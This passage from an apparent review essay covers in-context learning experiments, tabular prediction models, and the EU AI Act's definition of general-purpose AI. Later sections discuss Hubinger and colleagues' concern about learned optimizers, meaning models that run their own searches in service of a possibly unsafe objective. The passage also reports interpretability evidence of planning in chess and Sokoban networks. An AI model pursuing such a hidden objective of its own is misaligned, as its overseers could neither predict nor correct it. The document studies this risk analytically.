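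Raventós and colleagues then trained on two and four times as many sequences while keeping the list of vectors the same. Below a threshold somewhere between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768) vectors, the extra training moved the transformer toward memorizing, as one would expect from more training on the same vectors. Above the threshold, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, on the training vectors as well as on new ones, even though the memorizing estimator would have scored better on the training objective.

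The transformer might have been unable to remember so many vectors precisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorizing estimator by replacing each training vector with a cloud of nearby ones. The transformer still did better than the blurred estimator on new vectors, even with the amount of blur that worked best.

However, the number of vectors needed to make a model general depends on the model and how it was trained, as well as on the regression task. This threshold fell to between 2^11 and 2^12 for a smaller transformer. It also fell when training penalized large weights more strongly, though the model's predictions got worse. With larger problems and a larger model, it rose from roughly 2^14 vectors for eight measurements to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32.

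### Whether longer training brings memorizing back

Raventós and colleagues found what happens as the number of vectors grows, but not why a model would ever prefer the method with the worse training score. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. Ridge regression is a short formula, while the memorizing estimator has to carry a list that gets longer with every training vector. They model the preference for memorizing over generalizing after N training steps as:

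preference = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing method's average loss is, and ΔC is how much larger its complexity penalty is. Each method's complexity is estimated as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔC, come from fitting the formula to real training runs.

Early in training, N is small, so ΔC dominates and the model generalizes. As evidence accumulates, the first term grows, and eventually the model may switch to memorizing. The two terms are equal when

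N = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple the time before the switch. Adding vectors makes the list longer and reduces its advantage, so the switch can soon require an unrealistic amount of training.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this account on regression, a classification problem and a game of guessing which balls an urn contains. With intermediate numbers of training rules, their transformers learned the general method first and later lost it. For regression, the formula's predictions closely matched the transformers', with an average R² of 0.97 (1 would be perfect). Wider networks memorized more, which fits the higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for their larger model.

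The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer for two million steps, four times their usual length, and it kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the model's distance from the memorizing estimator matters too. If the two formulas' predictions are 1 unit apart, a model might start 0.20 from ridge regression and 1.10 from the memorizing estimator, and end 0.15 and 0.90 away. It would then have moved 0.05 closer to ridge regression but 0.20 closer to the memorizing estimator. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern with 256 and 512 training vectors, which was enough in their setup for generalization to last through 100,000 steps. They think all their models would probably memorize eventually.

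That prediction goes beyond their data, and their formula allows an exception. If there are so many vectors that the two methods predict almost the same results, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes such a limit for models that learn chains of symbols, where each symbol affects the odds of the next. With more than about 256 training chains, the models could memorize only some of them, and extrapolation suggests they would memorize none above about 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows a similar contrast in a simplified mathematical model of regression. The error on new vectors grew during training when there were 10 training vectors, but fell throughout when there were 100.

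One training run can produce both methods, which is a practical problem for developers. A model that handles new vectors well after 50,000 steps may handle them badly after 500,000, even though its training score improves throughout.

### How far apart the vectors lie

The number of vectors doesn't measure how similar they are. A million vectors that all point in nearly the same direction would teach a model little about the opposite direction. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures diversity by how widely the vectors spread. All the vectors had length 1, so each was a point on a sphere, and each model trained only on vectors within some angle of a chosen pole. An angle of 15° gives a small cap around the pole, and 180° gives the whole sphere.

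In the main experiments, each example had ten measurements and each sequence had 50 examples. Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120° or more did almost equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where there were no training vectors. The best predictor for vectors known to lie in the cap could not do this, because its estimate would never fall outside the cap.

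After only a few examples in a sequence, specialized models did beat ordinary least squares (ridge regression without the pull towards zero) on vectors from their own cap, because their training had already ruled out most of the sphere.

Unlike the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, the 120° threshold did not change with the number of measurements. It was also the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers, but noise with a variance of 0.25 moved it to about 135°. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere with three measurements and about 94% with ten, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Larger problems would therefore seem to need more diversity if it were measured as a share of the sphere.

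Goddard and colleagues also varied the spread and the number of vectors together, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 vectors each. Some models failed on new vectors even inside their own cap, some succeeded only inside it, and some succeeded everywhere. Models trained on many vectors from a small cap succeeded only inside it, while those trained on a few vectors scattered over a large cap failed on new vectors even within that cap. Predicting the outcome therefore required knowing both the spread and the number of vectors.

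In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared these measures with another that researchers use, the number of kinds of function in training. They repeated an experiment in which a model learns ordinary regression, regression where some weights are always zero, and a nonlinear variant. Training on all three together reduced the error sooner than training on any one of them, so a mixture can be easier to learn than its parts, as with the artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built.

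Kwon and colleagues base their own measure on the directions in which the weight vectors can point. Suppose there are 20 measurements, and some training vectors use only the first five while the rest use only the next five. They prove that a simplified transformer will still handle vectors that combine the two groups, given enough examples in each sequence. It fails on vectors that need the other ten measurements. If the test vectors are tilted by an angle θ out of the ten directions that training covered, the expected squared error rises by 10 sin²θ. That is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°, where the model does no better than by always answering zero. A GPT-2-style transformer showed the same pattern in experiments.

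They suggest that when models seem to go beyond their training, the new vectors are combinations of directions that training covered. This can't fully explain the results on the sphere. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that lean slightly in every direction, so by this measure it covers all ten. Models trained on that cap still failed elsewhere, so covering every direction may be necessary but is not always enough. The proof assumes that the training vectors are centred on zero and that each is as likely as its opposite, which isn't true of a small cap around a pole.

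### Endless instances, one method

All of these regression experiments used lists of numbers as inputs, a number as the output and squared error as the objective. Someone who inspected a single sequence from Raventós and colleagues' training data couldn't have told whether the full set used 64 weight vectors or a million. But training on 64 produced a model that relied on a stored list, while training on a million produced one that could work out weights that weren't in its training data. The two tasks were equally narrow in three of the usual senses, which are inputs, outputs and objective, even though they led to different solutions.

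The fourth sense, solution variety, does not explain this, because more weight vectors did not demand more methods. Ridge regression is one short program, and given enough examples it can estimate the weights closely, whether there are 100 possible vectors or infinitely many. With only 100, the memorizing estimator needs fewer examples to predict well, but it is also a single program. If ridge regression reaches the agreed score, the formal count of solutions is one, however many vectors there are.

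A program that stores the weight vectors must grow with their number. For a single vector, it can store eight numbers and ignore the examples. For 2^20 vectors, it must store about 8.4 million numbers, while the program for ridge regression is no longer than before. The variety of the training data therefore affected which method the model learned without changing how many methods the task required. A developer who wants a model that only remembers has to limit that variety, because a task that requires few methods doesn't guarantee such a model. A model that fits weights as it runs may not count as a learned optimizer, since it could compute the formula directly without searching.

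The number of kinds of function a system must fit is a closer measure of solution variety. Ridge regression can fit only straight-line relationships. If rent jumps by a fixed amount once a flat has a second bathroom, or rises and falls with the seasons, a straight line in those measurements will fit badly however many examples there are. A system that must fit any relationship between numbers needs either several methods or a much more general one.

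### A format for almost any question

TabPFN is an attempt at the more general method. It predicts a missing column of a table from the other columns, whatever the table is about. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it once, on about 100 million artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). To make each table, a program drew a random network of causes and effects and passed random numbers through it. Some links were small neural networks, others were decision trees, and others sorted values into categories. The program then picked some points in the network as the known columns and another as the column to predict.

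A user gives TabPFN a table's complete and incomplete rows together, and it fills in the missing values through in-context learning. Its weights therefore stay the same whether the table describes patients or alloys. On 28 regression data sets with at most 10,000 rows, it scored 0.923 with default settings, on a scale where the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0. CatBoost, a leading method that builds a new set of decision trees for each table, scored 0.872. TabPFN won on most of the data sets. Unlike ridge regression, it can fit curves and sudden steps.

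*TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Sidhoum and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to tables with a million rows, still training only on artificial data. Google has released a model of the same kind, which *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) presents as a single tool for both regression and classification. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) focuses on the collection of artificial tables instead of the network's design, because earlier projects often changed both at once, so it was unclear which change had helped. Designing that collection is the real-world version of choosing how many weight vectors to use and how widely to spread them, but there is no agreed way to measure the diversity of 100 million artificial tables.

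It is unclear whether TabPFN uses one method or many, as it is for the systems that solve ARC's puzzles. TabPFN is a single program, but it was trained to handle data with straight-line trends, steps, categories and missing values, and it may have learned a separate method for each.

However general TabPFN is, the version Hollmann and colleagues describe can use only the patterns in the rows it receives. If none of the flats in a table is above a nightclub, the table can't show how a nightclub affects the rent. Text-to-text regression removes this limit. A language model reads a description and writes the predicted number as text, as Google's T5 did when it rated how similar two sentences were. The description can mention the nightclub, and the model may have learned in earlier training that tenants dislike noise.

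Text can also express any other question with a numerical answer. The same model could have to estimate White's chance of winning from a chess position, or predict from a program's code how many seconds it will run. Squared error can score all of these answers. Regression on text is therefore a format, in the sense that Gardner and colleagues call question answering a format, and it requires about as many methods as answering arbitrary yes/no questions.

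Despite this breadth, language models aren't the best choice for ordinary tables. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a rival to TabPFN, describes language models adapted to tables as promising but weaker than specialized models when there is enough training data. The general format is useful mainly when the words carry information that the numbers lack. Specialized models have also begun to accept text, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* announcement includes a version for tables that contain it.

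Even without words, a system that predicts one value at a time can build outputs made of many values. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes how a model like TabPFN can produce new rows. The model predicts a range of likely values for the first column and picks one, then does the same for each later column, given the values already picked. Each step is an ordinary regression or classification that outputs a single value. If the columns held the successive letters of a sentence, the same procedure would write text one letter at a time, much as a language model does.

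## How does European law tell a narrow model from a general one?

Companies that sell AI models in the European Union, unlike researchers, have to settle whether a model like TabPFN does one task or many, because the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". Since 2 August 2025, these providers have normally had to document their models, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. These duties don't apply to narrow models, although products built on them may still fall under the Act's bans or its rules for high-risk systems.

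### The definition in the Act

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of other systems. How the provider sells it makes no difference, but models used only for research or prototyping before a market launch don't count. The definition mentions but doesn't require self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the training data itself, as in next-word prediction.

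The definition depends on what the trained model can do, not on the task its developers set, so a model trained only to predict the next word is general-purpose if it can summarize reports, repair programs and answer legal questions well. Counting "distinct tasks" would come close to measuring the variety of solutions required if tasks were distinct whenever they needed different methods. The Act doesn't include that rule, and it doesn't specify how many tasks make a range "wide".

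The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, offer two hints. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. The first hint relies on the size of the model and its training data, and the second on the output format, so neither involves counting tasks.

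### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn these hints into a test that providers can easily check. The Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, considers it unfeasible to list the tasks that a general model must perform. Instead, it normally treats a model as general-purpose if the model meets two conditions:

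- Its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with a billion parameters would then reach 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, so the figure combines both parts of Recital 98. The Act also sets a higher threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and requires the provider to assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

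The European Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This is reasonable, since text can express the answer to almost any task, but a model that can write anything may still do only one thing well. Computation is a weaker sign of generality because it measures the amount of training and not its variety. For example, a developer could use 10^24 operations to train a model only on chess.

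The Commission therefore allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets both conditions is not general-purpose if it can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that fails them is general-purpose if it can. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Their examples include these models, each trained with 10^24 operations:

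| What the model was trained on or for | Does it meet both conditions? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, because it produces text | No, if it does only this well |
| Making music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because it sings words | No, if it does only this well |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No, if it does only this well |
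| Modelling the weather or physical systems | No | No, if it does only this well |

The two conditions aren't always easy to apply. The guidelines treat a model that increases the resolution of images as meeting both, because it can generate images. But that model starts from an image, not text, so by the Commission's wording it shouldn't meet the second condition.

### What the exclusions take for granted

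In the harder cases, the decision depends on the phrase "narrow set of tasks", which the Commission doesn't define. Speech can be about anything, and a transcriber has to work out what the speaker means to choose between words that sound alike, such as "principal" and "principle". Perfect transcription might therefore require nearly as much background knowledge as translation. Transcription seems narrow because the job has one name and each recording has more or less one correct transcript. Playing video games also counts as narrow, though a racing game and a detective story require very different skills.

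The exclusions depend on what a model can do, not on what its provider sells it for. A model built only to translate would presumably be narrow, like the transcriber. The model behind Google Translate's "Advanced" mode would not, because it also answered users' questions. A provider also doesn't create a separate, narrow model by fine-tuning a general one, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

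The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, draws the line differently and counts some models of molecular structure as general-purpose. A model that outputs only molecular structures fails the Commission's second condition, however much computation went into it, and resembles the excluded models of physical systems. To bring it under the Act, someone would have to argue that it can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and that predicting a protein's shape and predicting how a drug binds to it, for instance, count as separate ones.

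*Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), which the Commission's AI Office published in April, proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for models that generate text or images. The Commission later raised it to 10^23, because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits and had been used only for research.

The draft also gave the example of a model trained only on code. The AI Office thought the model's provider could argue that it was narrow because it could do only coding tasks. The final guidelines, which count code as a form of text, leave this example out. Dropping it made sense, since code can be anything from a sorting function to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A provider could still argue that such a model is narrow, because the exception for narrow models remains.

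The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). The amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026) rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds definitions for two sizes of company. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also shows Article 3(63) with its old wording. The guidelines seem to be unchanged too. Those of July 2025 are the only ones on general-purpose models in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, whose list runs to July 2026.

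### Counting distinct tasks

The Act's definition was much looser in draft. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to cover systems that perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation, speech recognition and pattern detection. Uuk and colleagues warned that this might include even linear regression. Fitting one line is a very narrow task, but people can use it to find patterns in rents, crop yields and blood pressure. Uuk and colleagues also cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups thought their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition, and another 13% weren't sure.

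"Generally applicable" can mean that a system has many abilities, such as seeing, reading and planning, or that it works in many domains, here meaning sectors of the economy. It can also mean that the system performs many tasks or produces many different outputs. An image classifier has one ability and one task, and it usually picks its output from a short list of labels. But hospitals, farms and factories can all use image classifiers, so a classifier can be general by domain and narrow in the other respects. Driving a car is a single task in one sector but takes many abilities.

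The final Act relies on tasks, which at least avoids calling a technique general just because many industries use it. But counting tasks requires a list, and the lists that Uuk and colleagues found differ widely in length. O*NET, a database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements, which it also groups into about 300 broader activities. It counts recommending economic policies and advising on them as two tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. One proposal would have called a system general-purpose if it could carry out, say, ten tasks from an official EU list. Ten tasks are 0.05% of O*NET's task statements but almost 5% of BIG-bench's tasks.

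Uuk and colleagues also considered how well a system performs its tasks. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complicated report, but the result would be useless. Their other approaches are based on how easily a system adapts to new tasks and whether new abilities emerge as developers make it larger. They suggest that passing an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches should be enough for a system to count as general, though they don't set the thresholds and think the approaches work best together.

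Adaptability and emergence fit another definition they list, which requires that a system can do some tasks "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". Developers of a fixed-purpose system choose its tasks before training it, while users of a general one can choose tasks afterwards. This definition avoids the need for a complete list of tasks. But a developer might deliberately train one model on every task in BIG-bench. If the model could do only those 213 tasks, it would still count as fixed-purpose. The final Act does not require a model to do tasks it wasn't trained for, so that model could be general-purpose under the Act.

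### Testing abilities instead

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of tasks with a few broad abilities. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. Instructions can be written, spoken or given as a few examples. This step depends on the inputs a model can use, which play little part in the Commission's test. It would exclude METEO and an ordinary chess program. TabPFN is a less clear case, because each table it receives contains examples of what to predict.

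The remaining models take tests in four "cognitive domains":

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Burden and colleagues chose these from a list of 14 abilities that also includes navigation and social interaction. They accept that other choices would be defensible. The tests draw on a bank of more than 16,000 questions. A language model follows written rubrics to grade how much of each ability a question demands. It grades each ability separately because a puzzle may need a lot of reasoning but hardly any search. To measure reasoning at level 3, testers exclude questions that demand more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. A model's score in a domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

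The levels would mean more if they corresponded to human performance. Burden and colleagues propose a scale on which about one person in 1,000 can solve a problem at level 3, and one in 100,000 at level 5. Checking level 5 directly would take roughly 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

The last step combines the scores into one number. In an ordinary average, high scores offset low ones, so a model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets 4.0. The harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores, so the same model gets 2.5. For the 15 language models in the study, the choice made little difference because their scores were fairly even.

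The threshold mattered much more. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to the authorities, but suggest that 4.0 would match most people's idea of a general-purpose model. OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33 and would pass easily. Burden and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-4o as passing too, but they report an average of 3.90 for it, just below the threshold. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would also fail, at 3.73, although it is 405 times the size mentioned in Recital 98. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters would pass, at 4.13. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 2.30, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider ChatGPT-3.5 fairly general.

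These results reflect the difficulty of the problems a model can solve more than their variety. GPT-4o and o1 both take instructions and have abilities in all four domains. GPT-4o's scores are slightly more even, with a harmonic mean 0.06 below its ordinary average, compared with 0.14 for o1. If generality means breadth, it is hard to see why o1 would be general and GPT-4o narrow. A threshold like this does test whether a model performs "competently", as the Act's definition requires. To test for "a wide range of distinct tasks", the study relies on its choice of domains, and Burden and colleagues note that what counts as a wide range depends on what counts as a task.

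Tools also complicate the scoring, because a calculator can make up for weak arithmetic and a web search can supply facts the model never learned. A model could therefore fall below the threshold without tools and pass it with them, so Burden and colleagues want testers to decide in advance which tools to allow.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Some legal scholars and computer scientists doubt that the model is the right thing to regulate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers, and that each use has its own risks. These uses share only technical properties of the model, such as its size and the computation behind it. Such properties appeal to regulators because they are easy to measure, but are often poor proxies for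 harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, and relying on technical proxies sparingly.

Rules for particular uses would make it less important to decide whether a model is general. It would still be ambiguous how to describe a use, such as translation on a social network. Such rules would also do little about dangers that arise in training, before anyone has chosen a use.

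## Which kind of narrowness makes a learned optimizer less likely?

One danger in training is that it can produce a learned optimizer, a model that runs its own searches. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that restricted training tasks would make such models less likely. Their reasoning concerns how many different policies a task requires, so low solution variety matters more than narrow inputs, outputs or objectives. But low variety isn't enough on its own, because the only solution to some tasks is to search.

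### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so picking one policy out of eight takes three bits. For a system to perform well, something has to narrow down its possible policies. Training can do this in advance by tuning the model's responses, or the model can do it while running by searching for what suits the current instance. Similarly, a chess player can memorize openings at home or work out moves at the board.

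Their toy model turns this choice into a budget problem with four quantities:

- N is the number of instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimization, in bits, that training can apply. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization, in bits, that the trained model applies to each instance when it runs.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model capable of this.

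After spending f(x), training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning. A policy tuned for one instance is no use in the others, so training has to divide these bits among all N instances. The model doesn't have to divide its search, because it can apply all x bits to whichever instance it faces. Each instance therefore gets a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

The toy model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total as large as possible, without going over budget (f(x) ≤ P).

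One more bit of search adds a bit to every instance, while tuning needs N bits to do the same. If each extra bit of search takes more bits to produce than the last, training should keep adding search until the next bit would take N. The best x therefore satisfies f′(x) = N, unless the available bits run out first.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. As an invented example, suppose f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. Then f′(x) = 2x, so the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, where f(x) equals the whole budget P.

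| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x) | Tuning per instance | Total | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With one instance, the model hardly searches. With 20 instances, search supplies about 2% of the total. With 200, training goes entirely into building the learned optimizer, which gets twice as many bits per instance as tuning alone would.

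We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly what a developer loses by restricting tasks. Suppose the developer replaces the model that handles 200 instances with ten specialized models that handle 20 each, and splits the training budget equally, so each gets 1,000 bits. Each specialist does only 10 bits of search instead of 100, as the developer hoped. But its total per instance is (1,000 − 100)/20 + 10 = 55 bits, compared with 100 for the single model. To match that, each specialist would need 1,900 bits, so training all ten would take almost twice the original budget. Hubinger and colleagues thought a collection of specialized services might remain competitive with a general system, but in this example it would need a larger budget to do so.

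They admit that the toy model makes many questionable assumptions. For example, it assumes that f doesn't depend on N, because a search procedure looks much the same wherever a model uses it, but they concede that this can't be completely true. To search well for a chess move, a model has to know the rules and which moves look promising, which doesn't help it search for a proof. If each instance needed its own knowledge of this kind, f would rise with N. In an extreme case, f(x) might be Nx². The total would then be P/N − x² + x, and the best x would be 0.5 whether there were 20 instances or 200. Variety therefore favours search only to the extent that one search procedure can serve many instances.

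### Which limits lower N

Because N counts required policies, limits on the inputs, outputs or objective lower it only indirectly. A small input domain caps N, since 20 possible inputs can't require more than 20 policies, but the cap is often far too high to be informative. Answering arbitrary yes/no questions has a one-bit output and next-word prediction has a single objective, yet N is very large for both.

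Chess is a harder case. Its positions are very diverse, but tree search plays well in all of them, so N could be enormous or one, depending on whether the count allows search. A player who can calculate ahead needs only one method to handle positions that would otherwise require a huge number of separate instructions. It is also hard to decide where one instance ends and the next begins.

In the toy model, N should count the methods a task requires without search, because it describes what training would have to tune if the model did no searching. A developer who wants to avoid learned optimizers therefore needs a task that a few methods can cover without search. Adding three-digit numbers is such a task, because carrying digits is enough. Chess probably isn't, even though a single method, search, covers it.

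### When searching is the shorter program

A task with only one instance may still produce a learned optimizer. In Hubinger and colleagues' single-maze example, pressure for short programs could favour a general search over a stored route. The toy model doesn't account for this because it has no term for program length, so its optimal amount of search for one instance is almost zero.

The example works only if the maze is long. With 3,000 junctions, the stored route would take 3,000 bits, fewer than the 5,000 needed for a search program. So the length of each required policy matters, as well as the number of policies.

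It is unclear how strongly real training favours short programs. Hubinger and colleagues mention penalties on large weights, network designs that reuse weights, and a tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty. A small network also has no room for a long list. But they don't know how strongly realistic training favours learned optimizers. In the regression experiments, small transformers memorized the weight vectors when there were few of them, even though the general formula was short.

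Pressure for speed should have the opposite effect. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that, among the circuits of logic gates that solve a problem, neither the smallest nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a learned optimizer. Such circuits can't loop, so every step of a computation needs its own gates. They call this conjecture speculative.

A recurrent network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can run a longer search without more weights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that recurrence and memory make learned optimizers more likely. Two developers who train on the same narrow task could therefore get different results if only one uses a recurrent network.

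### Tasks that involve people

They also argue that a task's subject matters. People often act as optimizers, comparing options and choosing the one that best serves their aims. A model that predicts people well may have to represent this process, and Hubinger and colleagues think it could probably use the same machinery to run its own searches. The concern also applies to tasks that aren't about people, if people produced the training data, because modeling the writers helps predict what they wrote.

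If this is right, some tasks that look narrow are risky. A filter that sorts messages into honest and fraudulent ones has a one-bit output, but it may perform better if it models what the sender is trying to achieve. Predicting an alloy's strength from its ingredients doesn't require modeling anyone's goals. Next-word prediction is close to the worst case, because people wrote most of the text and had reasons for what they wrote.

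This argument is weaker than the one about variety, because a model can represent someone's aims without acting on them. A fraud filter, for example, could treat the sender's purpose as one more fact about the message, like its length. The argument is most plausible when the task is to imitate people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require something like human judgment, including motives for choosing one thing over another. A model that has to write what a good negotiator would write might do best by weighing offers as the negotiator does.

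Leaving human behaviour out of the task would not be enough to prevent search, though. The best evidence of learned planning comes from board games and puzzles, which hardly involve human behaviour.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer. Researchers have since learned to find plans inside some small networks.

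Leela Chess Zero is a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, with a neural network that guides a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network takes in one position and produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. Its designers didn't program it to look ahead, yet it reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess without the tree search.

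To find positions in which looking ahead would help, the researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela's network got right. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The network only has to output the first of these three moves, so information about the third inside the network would be a sign that it looks ahead.

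The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. They excluded the altered square and the square where the first move lands, because both were bound to matter. Of the other squares, the most influential had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

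They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar classifier on an untrained copy of the network.

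This is evidence of look-ahead, but not necessarily of search. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several, and they chose positions that call for calculation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves.

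In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network evaluates candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. The network doesn't always choose reliably between those moves. In one position where White could give checkmate immediately, it gave the checkmating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

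Leela's training also makes it a special case. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to predict the results of tree searches by an earlier version. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that building a search into a system might reduce the benefit of learning one. Leela's built-in search may instead have increased that benefit, by giving the network search results to predict.

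Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it doesn't always play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. In most of them, the right move was a sacrifice or an attack, and the last layers replaced it with something safer. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

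Sandmann and colleagues tested these positions with the tree search that produces the training data. The search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective didn't cause the network's mistakes. The preference for safety probably worked well in ordinary games, but the network also applied it to puzzles where it was wrong.

That result complicates Hubinger and colleagues' worry about learned optimizers, which is that a model will search in the service of a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a model that searches is likely to have a coherent objective, but concede that this may be wrong. Leela's network seems to combine look-ahead with habits that sometimes override it, and no single objective easily explains all its moves.

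### Planning in a box-pushing game

The puzzle game Sokoban is a better test, because a network can learn to play it without copying a tree search. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the type of network that later studies examined, uses a simple reward rule. The player gets 10 points for finishing a puzzle and one for pushing a box onto a target, and loses one for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step.

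Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this type on 250 million steps of play. It had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, but its three recurrent layers ran three times before each move. The researchers count a network as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

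Bush and colleagues looked for plans by training simple classifiers on the network's internal numbers for each square. These classifiers predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network was improving its plan. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point when these plans appeared.

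They then tried to change the plans in 200 puzzles they had built, where the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. They added to the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as one the player would never take and to point the player towards the long one. The player then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to make the player push a box along the longer of two routes, and succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases.

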